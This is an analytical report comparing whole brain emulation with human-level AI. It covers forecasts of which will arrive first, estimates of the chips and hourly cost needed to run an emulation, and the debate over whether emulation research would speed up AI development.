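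The second column gives an upper limit on emulation's chances. Even if a working emulation were certain to appear on the first day of 2045, it would beat AI only 15% of the time with the 2033 median for AI. Improving those odds against fast AI therefore requires an earlier first possible date, and speeding up the later stages won't be enough. Suppose a crash programme made emulation possible from 2035, with a median of 2045. The chance of emulation coming first would rise to 54% in the slow AI case, but only to 17% in the fast one. That is a big improvement, but it requires a median nearly two decades earlier than Sandberg's.

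### Why fast AI brings emulation forward, but not to first place

The calculation wrongly treats the two dates as independent. Better AI should help to trace neurons, design experiments and fit models to recordings, so if AI advances quickly, emulation will probably arrive sooner too.

This could help emulation arrive first only if tools well short of human-level AI removed most of the remaining work. McIntyre argued something similar at the 2023 workshop. He thinks transformers, the type of network behind large language models, could learn the brain's structure much as they learned language, and he discussed uploading a human within five years, by 2028. In Asimov Press, Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply along a chain of dozens of steps, many of which involve handling tissue and can go no faster than the chemistry allows. For example, if tracing and modelling made up half of a 20-year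 programme, AI that did both instantly would still leave ten years of laboratory work.

Human-level AI would presumably help much more, but by then emulation has lost the race. It would also take time to finish. One rough estimate is that, starting from human-level AI and today's neuroscience, a human emulation would take six months if everything worked the first time and about $10 billion of equipment were available, and more realistically over a year. Several steps resist hurrying:

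- Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to measure how synapses change.
- A careful team would emulate at least one mouse before destroying a human brain, and even an optimistic cycle of building and testing takes about two months.
- Fixing, swelling and staining a human brain takes several weeks however many technicians are available.
- Scanning the brain in three months instead of a year would take about 64,000 of the improved microscopes. The world now makes a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year.

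A superintelligent system might find a much faster way to scan, but there are physical reasons to doubt it. The scanner has to collect petabytes of information about one person from features around 15 nanometres across, spread through more than a litre of tissue. Methods that leave the brain alive either blur this detail or cannot reach deep enough. A year is therefore a plausible low estimate of the delay, but it is a guess, because it assumes that a superintelligent system would not invent a faster method.

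Emulation forecasts are easy to misread because the date of emulation is linked to the date of human-level AI. If human-level AI always delivered emulation one year later, unless emulation had already happened, an AI median of 2033 would move the emulation median from 2064 to about 2034. The chance of emulation coming first would still be 4%. The earlier median would come entirely from cases where AI arrives first, but someone who saw only the new date might think emulation had become much more likely to precede AI.

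The link probably also makes emulation less likely if AI progress is slow. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2045, AI tools may well be weaker than people now expect, and emulation researchers will have had less help from them. The 32% is then too high, unless a stall in AI leads to much more funding for brain research.

An emulation that arrived a year after human-level AI could still matter if governments had halted AI development in the meantime. Without a halt, AI would have a year to improve before the emulation arrived.

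### How much confidence the dates deserve

Sarma and colleagues describe AI forecasting as immature. No long-range forecast of AGI has yet reached its target date, so nobody knows whose methods work. People in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents in the Grace survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different phrasings of a single definition can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years. In the survey a year earlier, the median for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060.

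Sarma and colleagues find one fairly robust signal, a shift towards earlier dates across surveys, markets and computing models. They recommend using forecasts to prepare for a range of futures rather than planning around one date.

Emulation forecasts are less well supported than AI forecasts. Very few people have made one, and they are not independent of each other. Sandberg co-wrote the roadmap, built the 2014 model, chaired the Foresight workshops and is thanked in Schons's essay. Most people who forecast emulation want it to happen, which may make them optimistic, though it also means they know the work. There is no prediction market on emulation dates with thousands of participants, and there are no repeated surveys to show how opinion is changing.

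One can be more confident that human-level AI will arrive before brain emulation than about when either will arrive. Emulation has the earlier central date only if an optimistic estimate, such as Schons's late 2040s, is paired with one of the slower AI forecasts, and then only by a few years. If AI arrives in the 2030s, a median emulation forecast of 2064 would have to be decades too late for emulation to be more likely to come first.

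### The Foresight workshops and the hedge against an AI stall

According to the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, the case for speeding up emulation depends on avoiding new risks and on two conditions about timing. One is that AGI is not extremely close. This condition fails if the company leaders who expect AGI within four years are right, but holds if the surveys are right. In an informal poll, the participants disagreed about AGI but leaned towards taking short timelines seriously. One speaker had cut her estimate for dangerous AI from ten years to five.

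Researchers also disagreed about whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough. Besides McIntyre's talk on a five-year timeline, David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, presented a plan for uploading within ten years that relied on expansion microscopy and on AI to fill in missing parameters. Another group wanted to model the brain's non-neuronal cells and the signals that bypass synapses, and expected a complete model to take 50 years. If an emulation needs those cells, the fast plans leave out a component that could take decades longer to model than they allow, which is the kind of bottleneck Alstott warned about.

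Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that more than sixty people met in Berkeley the following year. They still had no consensus on the best path to emulation, and the funding and time each path would need remained uncertain. The organisers had hoped to publish an updated roadmap at the meeting, but a working group there estimated that it would need a few more months.

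Short AI timelines had also changed what participants wanted to build. Alongside faithful emulation, the 2024 workshop considered "lo-fi" approaches, which model a whole brain from partial data. A 2023 proposal was to film a mouse throughout its life, train a neural network to behave like it, and then compare the network with a scan of the mouse's brain wiring, for about $10 million. Cruder methods are more likely to be ready before human-level AI. But the argument for developing emulation first depends on copying a person's values accurately, and lower fidelity weakens that argument.

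Koene, who works at the emulation non-profit Carboncopies, recommends emulation as a hedge in case scaling stops yielding progress before AGI arrives. He argues that people who had already started on emulation would then be well placed. His case doesn't require emulation to arrive before AGI if AI advances quickly.

The race model supports part of this. Someone who thinks AI medians of 2033 and 2050 are equally likely should give emulation about an 18% chance of coming first, and nearly nine-tenths of that chance comes from the 2050 case. Almost all the value of trying to get emulation first is therefore in worlds where AI progress is slow. Those worlds also allow more time to make AI safe by other means, so a safer substitute may be less urgent when it is achievable. Koene wants the hedge to help people build AGI, so emulation could also end the slowdown that gave it a chance of coming first.

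In 2024, Koene expected the outcome of scaling to be clear within a few years. Companies are still rapidly increasing their spending, so it is too early to judge. A funder could wait for the result, but would lose several years of slow biological work. A cheaper compromise is to fund work on the brains of small animals now. Schons estimates that a serious programme on brains with fewer than a million neurons would cost about $100 million, and researchers need those results before anyone can sensibly spend billions on scanning a human brain.

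## Computing estimates: what an emulation would cost to run

Even if emulation arrived before human-level AI, it could replace AI only if people could afford to run enough copies. No one has built a human brain emulation, so estimates of the running cost start from how much a computer would have to calculate and store.

### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues analyse two scenarios for a human brain. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and lets each synapse weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after heavy use. The computer updates everything 10,000 times a second, which is once every 0.1 milliseconds. An update takes about 345 operations for a neuron and 8 for a synapse. A brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, so running at the speed of a living brain takes

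345 × 10,000 × 86 billion ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second for the neurons, and

8 × 10,000 × 170 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for the synapses.

Synapses account for 98% of the total, which also rounds to 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

One emulation needs about 209,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Colossus, a cluster built by the AI company xAI, had 100,000 when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Its theoretical peak was about seven times what an emulation requires, but an H100 reaches its peak only on the large, regular matrix multiplications that AI models use. A brain simulation is too irregular for that, so the chip count is based on the H100's ordinary circuits, which do about 67 trillion operations a second.

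Moving the data is harder still. If the computer reads 16 bytes for every synapse at every step, it has to move 27 billion gigabytes a second. An H100 chip can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so the emulation would need nine million of them.

Most of this computation is unnecessary. Cortical neurons fire between one and five times a second on average, so in more than 99.9% of the steps, no spike reaches a given synapse. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating all the change since the previous spike at once. This takes about 100 operations per spike, which at one spike a second reduces the computation for synapses 800-fold.

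The whole simulation speeds up much less, by about 44 times, because the neurons still need updating at every step. Chips also handle scattered spikes inefficiently and have to send many of them to other chips. A realistic gain is roughly 10 to 50 times, and the lower end is easier to defend because published tests cover only networks that fit on one chip.

Neither scenario includes long-term learning. Adding it roughly doubles the computation, to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, assuming the update rules are known. The computation would then need about 9,000 chips, if event-driven simulation gives a 25-fold gain and storing numbers at half the usual precision doubles each chip's speed. One version of this calculation gives 5,000, apparently because it counts the benefit of half precision twice. The discrepancy doesn't change the final number of chips, because memory requires more chips than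 computation does.

### Why memory decides the number of chips

An idle synapse needs no computation, but the computer still has to store it. With the extra data for learning, each synapse takes about 32 bytes, so the whole brain takes roughly 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing 3 to 5 petabytes would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips.

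A plausible central estimate is nevertheless 20,000 chips. This depends on using half precision, which reduces the data from 5 petabytes to about 3.5, and on deleting the weakest synapses, which reduces it to about 2. The table shows the effect of each step, with a newer chip, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, for comparison.

| Assumption | Data to store | H100 chips (80 GB) | Blackwell Ultra chips (288 GB) |
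|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, every synapse | 5 petabytes | 62,500 | 17,400 |
| Half precision | 3.5 petabytes | 43,750 | 12,200 |
| Half precision, about 40% of synapses deleted | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 6,900 |
| Half precision, about 70% of synapses deleted | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 3,500 |

The central estimate of 20,000 is therefore the third row rounded down. The rounding changes the estimate much less than deleting the weak synapses does. A few synapses in a brain are very strong and most are weak, so removing the weak ones might do little harm, but nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. Some of the deleted synapses might have grown stronger as the person learned. If deletion turns out to damage the emulation, the count goes back to about 44,000, or about 56,000 if the learning data also has to stay at full precision.

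Chips with more memory cut the number needed by a factor of 3.6, but they cut the cost by less because each one costs more to rent. Computation also becomes the limit again, because the about 7,000 Blackwell Ultras that could hold the 2-petabyte version would still have to do as much ordinary arithmetic as 9,000 H100s.

These estimates could also be far too low. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out the brain's supporting cells and the chemicals that alter how neurons respond, and they note that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five. Their figures cover only running a finished emulation, and they found no reliable way to estimate how much computing it would take to fit one to the data.

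### Why an emulation can't think much faster than a person

The strategic case for emulation often assumes that emulations would think very fast, at a thousand times human speed in Salamon's example. Current hardware can't run emulations that fast because the chips have to stay synchronized.

A spike can affect a neuron simulated on another chip, so every chip has to finish a step and exchange its spikes before any of them starts the next. To match the speed of a living brain, each step can take at most 100 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each one holds about 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes about 11 microseconds. Running five times faster than a living brain allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves about 9 for synapses and communication. Running ten times faster allows only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons.

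Five times human speed is therefore close to the maximum, and reaching it would require the synapse computations to take very little time. Running in real time would use nearly half of the 20,000 chips by the less generous central estimate above, so twice human speed is a safer guess.

More chips would shorten the calculation at each step, but not the time a message takes to cross the network. At a hundred times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, which is about as long as it takes to send one message and receive a reply. At a thousand times human speed, a step is so short that light travels only 30 metres. An emulation that fast would need a very different machine, probably one that keeps memory and computation in the same place, as the brain does.

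### The price of an hour's thought

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so renting 20,000 of them costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. If the emulation thinks at human speed, an hour of its thought also costs $40,000. At five times human speed it would cost $8,000, and at twice human speed, which is more likely, it would cost $20,000. If no synapses were deleted, the emulation would cost roughly twice as much at each speed.

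The price of a supercomputer provides a check on the rental figure. El Capitan, in California, has about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold every synapse at full precision. Machines of this class typically cost about $600 million. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is nearly $14,000 an hour before electricity and staff. The $40,000 rental estimate is therefore probably within a factor of ten of the true cost for the model it describes.

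A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so an emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as the person it copied. In practice it might cost somewhat more, because its owner would also pay the full rate for eight hours of sleep every night. People form memories badly without sleep, and a faithful copy presumably would too. The owner could avoid this expense by restarting the emulation from a rested state each morning, but it would then forget the previous day's work.

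AI is far cheaper than either. A language model uses about 3,000 tokens (word fragments) to write a 2,000-word memo, which costs between 3 and 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulation running at human speed that took three hours to write the same memo would cost $120,000, roughly two million times as much. The estimate for the language model leaves out the lengthy reasoning many models do before they answer, but even with a hundred times as many tokens, the memo would cost less than $10.

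A leading language model might need 8 to 16 H100s for each running copy, so the chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. If future models need 100 chips per copy, that falls to 200 copies. If the forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 is right, all the AI chips in the world could support only about 2,000 emulations, and 1% of the chips could support 20. That hardware could not run large numbers of emulated people to check the output of AI systems.

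A buyer would therefore pay for an emulation only when the work required a human and no living human could do it. This rules out most proposed uses. If a company wants a trusted person to approve an important decision, it can hire the original person for $200 an hour. Testing the same person a thousand times from the same starting state would require an emulation, because nobody can do that with a living volunteer, but the market for it would be very small compared with the market for AI.

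### Could emulations become much cheaper?

These are today's prices, but a human emulation is unlikely before the late 2040s. Zanichelli and colleagues find that El Capitan has about 540 times as much memory as Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of two decades earlier, in 2004. If memory per dollar grew at that rate from now on, the cost of an emulation would fall 200-fold in about 17 years. An emulation that arrived on Schons's optimistic date might then cost no more than a senior professional does now.

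This is probably too optimistic, since part of the growth in supercomputer memory came from higher spending. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold over the same period, and links between chips have improved more slowly than either chip speed or memory bandwidth. Emulations depend unusually heavily on memory and those links, so cheaper hardware will probably help AI more than emulation.

Simpler neuron models could make an emulation faster and lower its price per hour of thought. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs perhaps a hundredth of the computation of a five-compartment one, so the chips would finish each step sooner. But the number of chips would hardly change, because every synapse would still take up memory. Schons's estimate of about 20,000 processors for even the simplest human model is consistent with this. A simpler model might also leave out something that matters to the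 person's character.

The figure most favorable to cheap emulation comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. One counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to reproduce its performance. Another takes a part of the brain whose function computers can already perform, such as part of the visual system, and scales up the computation they use to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

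This is about 14,000 times fewer than the detailed model's 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and roughly a thousand times fewer than the event-driven version. Carlsmith warns that the science is far from settled, that the experts he reached may have favoured low numbers, and that memory is a separate constraint. Memory matters most for emulation. Even a radically simplified model that stored just one byte per synapse would need 170,000 gigabytes for its synapses, or about 2,100 H100s, at over $4,000 an hour. Cutting computation a thousandfold would therefore reduce the price only about tenfold.

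Carlsmith's estimate is also for performing the tasks with whatever software does them best. A program could match a person's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second without resembling any person internally. If he is right, his estimate is at least as good a reason to expect cheap synthetic AI as to expect cheap emulations.

To avoid the memory problem, developers could train a much smaller network to imitate a finished emulation, a technique called distillation. They would record what the emulation did in many situations and adjust the small network until it did the same. If the brain divides neatly into regions, they could record each region's activity and train a small replacement for it, which would give them a lot of data quickly. They would learn far less from each hour if they could observe only the emulation's behaviour. Generating a year of behaviour at human speed would cost about $350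 million and require a possibly conscious person to live through that year.

This would probably work best for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour. Capturing how somebody's beliefs and loyalties change over months would be much harder, because the developers would need examples that last for months. The small network would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, so, like the language model trained on a diary, it might behave quite differently from the person in situations its training didn't cover. The safety argument relied on the copy having the person's motives, but a network trained to act like a trustworthy person raises the same doubts as any other AI trained to do so.

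### What a thousandfold error would change

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, so the central estimate could be a thousand times too high or too low. The table is based on an emulation running at human speed, the forecast of 40 million chips, and an AI price of 6 cents for the memo.

| | A thousand times cheaper | Central estimate | A thousand times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for one emulation | 20 | 20,000 | 20 million |
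| Price of an hour's thought | $40 | $40,000 | $40 million |
| Compared with a $200-an-hour professional | One-fifth | 200 times | 200,000 times |
| Three-hour memo, compared with AI | 2,000 times | 2 million times | 2 billion times |
| Emulations the world's chips could run | 2 million | 2,000 | 2 |

An error of this size would invalidate the comparison with human workers. At $40 an hour, emulations would cost less than professionals, and two million of them would be a substantial workforce. AI would still be cheaper for any task it does acceptably, though only by a factor of about 20 if the model uses a hundred times as many tokens. However cheap the chips were, emulations could not run a thousand times faster than a person if separate chips had to exchange signals at every 0.1-millisecond step.

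## Evidence on spillover: would emulation research speed AI up?

Even if an emulation cost too much to compete with AI, AI developers could still use what researchers learned while building it. If this spillover is large enough, a programme meant to beat AI or slow it down would bring human-level AI closer.

### Understanding may come before copying

The basic problem, which Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence*, is that an emulation needs an enormous amount of detail about one person's brain, while brain-inspired AI needs only some of the principles by which brains work. Researchers collecting the detail may well discover the principles before they can build an emulation.

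Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that Bostrom considered brain-inspired AI more dangerous than either synthetic AI or emulation. Engineers would find it harder to give brain-inspired AI the values they wanted, because it would be messier than an AI designed from scratch. It would also lack the compassion that a copied person would have. Eth draws the combined effect as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls as an AI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply as it approaches an exact copy of a decent person. Bostrom concluded that promoting synthetic AI might be better even if emulation is safer, because pushing for emulation could produce brain-inspired AI by accident.

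The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on data. Its left-hand side also looks less well supported than it did in 2017, since developers now train synthetic AI on data and its internals are fairly messy too. The right-hand side matters more here, because if safety does rise only near the end, a project that stops early could leave the world worse off than if nobody had started it.

### The argument that emulation research is harmful by default

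The 2026 post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, by tsvibt, develops this worry at length. tsvibt claims no expertise in neuroscience and describes the post's opinions as mostly recent. tsvibt accepts that a true human emulation would probably be worth its risks, but objects to the route there, which tsvibt expects to pass through many partial emulations.

Real projects get noisy and incomplete data about whatever is easiest to reach. Small brains are easier to measure than large ones, and fast electrical signals are easier to measure than changes in gene activity that take hours. tsvibt thinks it very unlikely that a project would instead spend 95% of its time building a scanner, learn nothing about brains along the way, and then get all its data at once. At each stage of data collection, researchers can model some of what makes a brain capable, though not a whole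 person. Such a partial emulation need not speak or resemble anyone. tsvibt would count a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation, and also the tools and knowledge for making one.

AI developers are then better placed than anyone to use the results, because their job is to turn pieces of intelligence into working products. tsvibt cites AI safety research as a precedent. Researchers studied how advanced AI might work in order to make it safe. They haven't succeeded, but tsvibt thinks their published ideas sped up AI.

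Emulation research brings its benefit only at the end. Like Bostrom, tsvibt expects a useful emulation to be much easier to make than a trustworthy one, so a project that stalls will probably have made something capable but not especially human.

The argument applies only to projects that make real progress. tsvibt expects ordinary neuroscience to produce few dangerous partial emulations any time soon, because it isn't aimed at making them. An emulation programme that learned very little would waste money, but it wouldn't help AI much.

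### Could a project keep its results from AI developers?

A large project could try to keep its work secret until it had a working emulation. tsvibt doubts that anyone could do so to the end, and the project's likely size and length support that doubt. Scanning alone might take thousands of workers, and even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is about two decades away. Over that time, people change jobs and take what they know with them. Even a rumour that a method works could help rivals decide where to look. A secret project would also lose the help of outside neuroscientists, who might have noticed its mistakes.

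tsvibt allows one exception. Suppose another group had already discovered how the brain learns but hadn't yet turned the discovery into a powerful AI. An emulation project would then have little left to leak, and might have a short enough distance to go that secrecy was practical.

Real emulation projects have to leave out some detail to save computing power, and deciding what to leave out requires some understanding of how the brain works. They also have to build small models to test their methods. Nobody would need to understand the brain if a machine could record the position of every atom in it and a computer could simulate them all, but no real project can do anything like this.

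Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, made a similar point in the comments on the post. He said even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine, so anyone who wants a usable copy has to work out the game's logic.

A commenter objected that a complete copy might still teach people very little. Researchers can already read every internal value in a language model, and this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence. tsvibt answered that developers wouldn't need a theory. They could take an emulated piece of mouse cortex, make it many times larger, and train it as a component of an AI system. It's unclear whether this would work. Cortex that evolved to serve a mouse may not improve just because it is made larger, and the cost of running detailed neurons would put developers off. But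 developers try many components without knowing why they work, so a lack of understanding would do little to keep emulation research from speeding up AI.

AI developers would probably benefit most from knowing how the brain learns. An emulation project could avoid studying this and model only the brain's fast electrical signals. tsvibt replies that the resulting emulation might behave like the person for 30 seconds, which would make it about as useful as a language model, and we already have those.

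Another commenter hoped that such short-lived copies could solve larger problems together. Each copy would answer one small question, passing parts of it to other copies, and their combined answers would solve a problem that no single copy could. tsvibt asked whether 30-second humans arranged this way could plausibly save the world within five years, and said that whether this kind of research is harmful might depend on the answer. At $40,000 an hour, 30 seconds of emulated thought costs about $330, so a problem that took a million such steps would cost about $330 million.

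It's hard to avoid spillover without giving up what makes emulation attractive. Secrecy is the partial exception, since a project that kept its findings secret could in principle still finish.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

A project that lacks data on some part of the brain can train a model to fill the gap. tsvibt thinks this makes spillover worse and weakens the safety case.

Suppose researchers have the wiring of a human brain but don't know how its synapses change. They could add an artificial learning rule and adjust it until the system performs well. But many rules would perform well, and most would differ from the human one. The finished system might pass for the original person for half a minute, then slowly become less like them as the artificial rule changed its synapses. It's much easier to train a system to be useful than to be human in the ways that matter. The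 project would also show AI developers how to combine pieces of a brain with ordinary machine learning to get a more capable system.

How serious this is depends on what the researchers train the model to do. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to collect data on both structure and activity from small animals, and to train models that predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules. If this works, they can apply the models to brains whose activity nobody can record. One study in mouse cortex gives the idea some support, since it found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. A model trained to match measurements of real neurons stays closer to biology than one trained until the whole brain behaves intelligently. But strength is only one property of a synapse, and tsvibt points out that the slower changes, over hours and days, would be much harder to infer from structure.

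A funder could therefore ask a project team which kind of training it plans to use. Heavy reliance on training for overall performance is a bad sign for anyone who wants emulation because of its human values.

### Do AI companies need the help?

One objection to tsvibt's argument is that spillover is the wrong thing to worry about. AI companies are already improving their systems quickly without help from brain research. They will build superintelligent AI anyway unless governments stop them, in which case leaks from emulation research matter less.

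tsvibt replies that this undermines the case for emulation as well. People want an emulated human because it could do something that AI cannot yet do, such as improve itself enough to protect humanity from AI. If brains have an ability like this, then a project that succeeds must at some point have put the ability into a computer, where others could copy it. If brains have no such ability, it is unclear what the emulation is for. tsvibt adds that a ban on AI development would not make leaks harmless, because emulation research would go on producing new ideas for AI during the ban.

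This is a good reply to people who want emulations because they'd be more capable than AI, but a weaker one to people who want them because they'd be more trustworthy. An emulated person no cleverer than existing AI could still be valuable for checking its work, if the price were low enough, and a project with that aim wouldn't have to discover any new ability. But the project would still have to reproduce human learning, and nobody knows how much today's AI would gain from that.

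### Byrnes's defence of brain mapping

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Steven Byrnes (2023) defends one part of emulation research, mapping the wiring of whole brains, but hopes that scientists work out the algorithm of the cortex later rather than sooner.

The combination makes sense because Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm throughout, which AI developers would like to have and which he regards as dangerous. The other part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, contains the core of our innate drives. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Humans can be kind, so an AI with sufficiently similar drives could be kind too, and a map of these circuits might help people design an AI's motives.

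He then argues that a whole-brain map would tell us much more about the drives than about the cortex. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and a small laboratory can study one patch of it in great detail, with findings that should apply fairly well to the rest. A map is a snapshot, so it doesn't show how the cortex learns. The groups of neurons behind the drives all differ, and scientists carefully describe only about ten of them a year. At that rate, describing three thousand groups would take 300 years. A map could show scientists which groups to study first, though it wouldn't explain them by itself.

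Marblestone and Payne propose a similar programme in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They note that the cubic-millimetre maps of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Developers currently shape a language model's behaviour partly with people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Marblestone and Payne worry that this trains outward behaviour without determining the system's internal drives, and they hope that studying the brain's reward circuits will lead to a better method. Byrnes says he played some role in creating their proposal, so it isn't fully independent support for his.

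In the discussion under the post, tsvibt conceded that a project that only mapped wiring would not produce an emulation, and wasn't sure how much it would help AI. But tsvibt thought that publishing a complete map would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. tsvibt was also sceptical of the benefit, reasoning that research safe enough to publish probably avoids the central questions about how intelligent minds work, and so can't show what would keep a very intelligent mind's values stable.

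Much of their disagreement was about how to treat bad precedents. Both accept that people have often justified speeding AI up slightly by claiming a large gain in safety, and that the results have been poor. tsvibt concludes that funders cannot reliably pick out the good projects and should start with a strong presumption against every project. Byrnes thinks the bar for a proposal should be high but not impossible to meet, so somebody has to examine each one. He notes that work on what goals an AI should have is almost entirely unnecessary to build a powerful AI, which is why most AI developers ignore it.

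They also differ about how much time there is. tsvibt suggested, using illustrative figures, that shortening a 30-year pause in AI development to 28 years would not be worth a 0.1% better chance of solving the safety problem. Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to achieve a pause like that, so he puts more weight on preparing. Even so, he imagines his preferred project producing a basic map of a human brain only in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short.

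The two largely agree about emulation itself, however. Byrnes wrote that if somebody announced a plan for emulation research without giving details, he would guess that it was harmful, though he holds this view weakly. He does see benefits in emulation. One, listed by a reviewer of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, is that governments could ban synthetic AI more easily if emulations filled its place in the economy. But Byrnes says that achieving emulation before human-level AI has traditionally seemed unrealistic, because people trying to build an emulation would come to understand the brain on the way. His defence of mapping therefore supports funding work on innate drives, and it would apply even if nobody ever finished an emulation.

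### Tools that might favour emulation

Eth suggests choosing tools that help emulation more than they help brain-inspired AI. He thinks speeding up emulation would be good only if it gained significantly on brain-inspired AI, so that emulation became more likely to come first without brain-inspired AI also becoming more likely to.

Eth's candidate is the nanoscale neural probe, a device small enough to record activity within individual synapses in a living brain. Large numbers of them could record a whole circuit's chemical and electrical signals at once. Nobody has built such probes. Eth argues that emulation probably can't succeed without them, because much of the brain's processing happens at scales smaller than a cell, and a scan of dead tissue doesn't show it in action. Brain-inspired AI depends more on concepts than on fine detail, so its developers would find the probes useful but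 could manage without them. The probes should therefore help emulation more than brain-inspired AI.

This principle is sensible but hard to apply, as his example shows. The probes would show how synapses change in a living brain, which is the main thing missing from today's models. But the same recordings would also be the best available evidence about how brains learn, and Eth himself lists the probes among the technologies that would help brain-inspired AI.

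A tool could also speed up emulation more than brain-inspired AI and still leave emulation second. Suppose, with invented dates, that brain-inspired AI would arrive in 2050 and emulation in 2080, and that better probes bring emulation forward by fifteen years and brain-inspired AI by five. Emulation would then arrive in 2065, still twenty years after brain-inspired AI, and the more dangerous technology would arrive in 2045 instead of 2050. The relative gain is useful only if it makes emulation arrive first.

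### What neuroscience has given AI so far

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* lists 20 major advances in deep learning and sorts them by how much they owe to neuroscience. The two it rates as strongly influenced are the idea of a neural network (1958) and the convolutional network (1989), a design for recognising images that is partly based on the visual system. Five more have a weak connection, meaning that engineers or mathematicians could plausibly have found them without neuroscience. The other 13 have no connection. They include backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's connections, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

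Even some of the weak connections may run from AI to neuroscience. Temporal-difference learning, which trains a system on the errors in its own predictions of reward, came from behavioural psychology and mathematics in the 1980s. Nearly a decade later, researchers found that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way. The memo also cites Gershman (2024), who argues that in the usual examples, ideas have mostly passed from AI to neuroscience.

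A count like this gives every advance equal weight, but the two strong cases are among the oldest and most basic, and the field would look very different without the neural network. A funder, though, needs to know what the next discovery about brains would add, and the count shows few recent contributions. Four of the five weak cases and both strong ones date from before 2012, and the memo's author considers the contribution of the last five years negligible.

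Some investors expect this to change. Flourish, a company that reportedly raised $500 million in June 2026, wants to find what one of its neuroscientists calls "the core algorithm" of the brain. It plans to collect data at several scales, from very small structures upwards. According to tsvibt, another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding.

Flourish's $500 million is about 17 times what emulation probably receives in a year, but less than 0.1% of what the four largest technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. It shows that a well-funded group already wants partial results, so tsvibt doesn't have to assume that AI developers would be interested. But investors often pay for a small chance of a very large return, so the funding doesn't show that the brain has a single core algorithm, or that the algorithm would improve on current AI.

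Flourish also makes it harder to judge how much an emulation programme would itself speed up AI. If the company would discover the algorithm anyway, emulation researchers who publish it a year earlier would speed up AI by at most a year. But if Flourish is short of good data, a public emulation programme might supply it.

### The one-day estimate

The memo estimates how much sooner human-level AI would arrive if somebody spent $100 million on emulation first. In simplified form, the calculation is

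speed-up = *F*₁ × *F*₂ × one year,

where *F*₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and *F*₂ is $100 million divided by a year's spending on the kinds of neuroscience that could help AI. The date of human-level AI drops out. If AI is ten years away instead of five, neuroscience has twice as long to contribute, but the $100 million is only half as large a share of what the world will have spent by then.

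| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress from neuroscience (*F*₁) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of relevant yearly spending (*F*₂) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Speed-up | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The central estimate of 3% is a judgement based partly on the list of advances and partly on budgets. AI research and development costs $100 billion to $200 billion a year, while relevant neuroscience costs $2 billion to $4 billion. If neuroscience contributed much more than its roughly 2% share of the spending, AI companies would be making a large mistake by not funding more of it. They might be making that mistake, since companies tend to neglect research that pays off slowly. The author considers zero the single most likely value for *F*₁.

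These numbers are rough and come from an appendix that the author says the language model Claude mostly wrote. The calculation also uses two different ranges for relevant neuroscience, $2 billion to $4 billion a year when estimating *F*₁ and $1 billion to $2 billion for *F*₂. Using the higher range for both would halve the central estimate to less than half a day.

The estimate also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as an average dollar of relevant neuroscience. tsvibt argues that it would help more, because emulation research focuses on the parts of the brain that produce intelligence. If each dollar helped ten times as much, the central estimate would be about eight days.

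"A day" can also mislead because it is an average. The high value of 10% comes from a scenario in which neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of finding something fundamental that brings AI forward by five years. That averages one year per decade, or 10%, but in most decades neuroscience would contribute nothing, and in a few it would contribute five years. An expected speed-up of 0.8 days is equivalent to about a 1 in 2,400 chance that the $100 million brings AI forward by five years. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may take that chance more seriously than a difference of one day.

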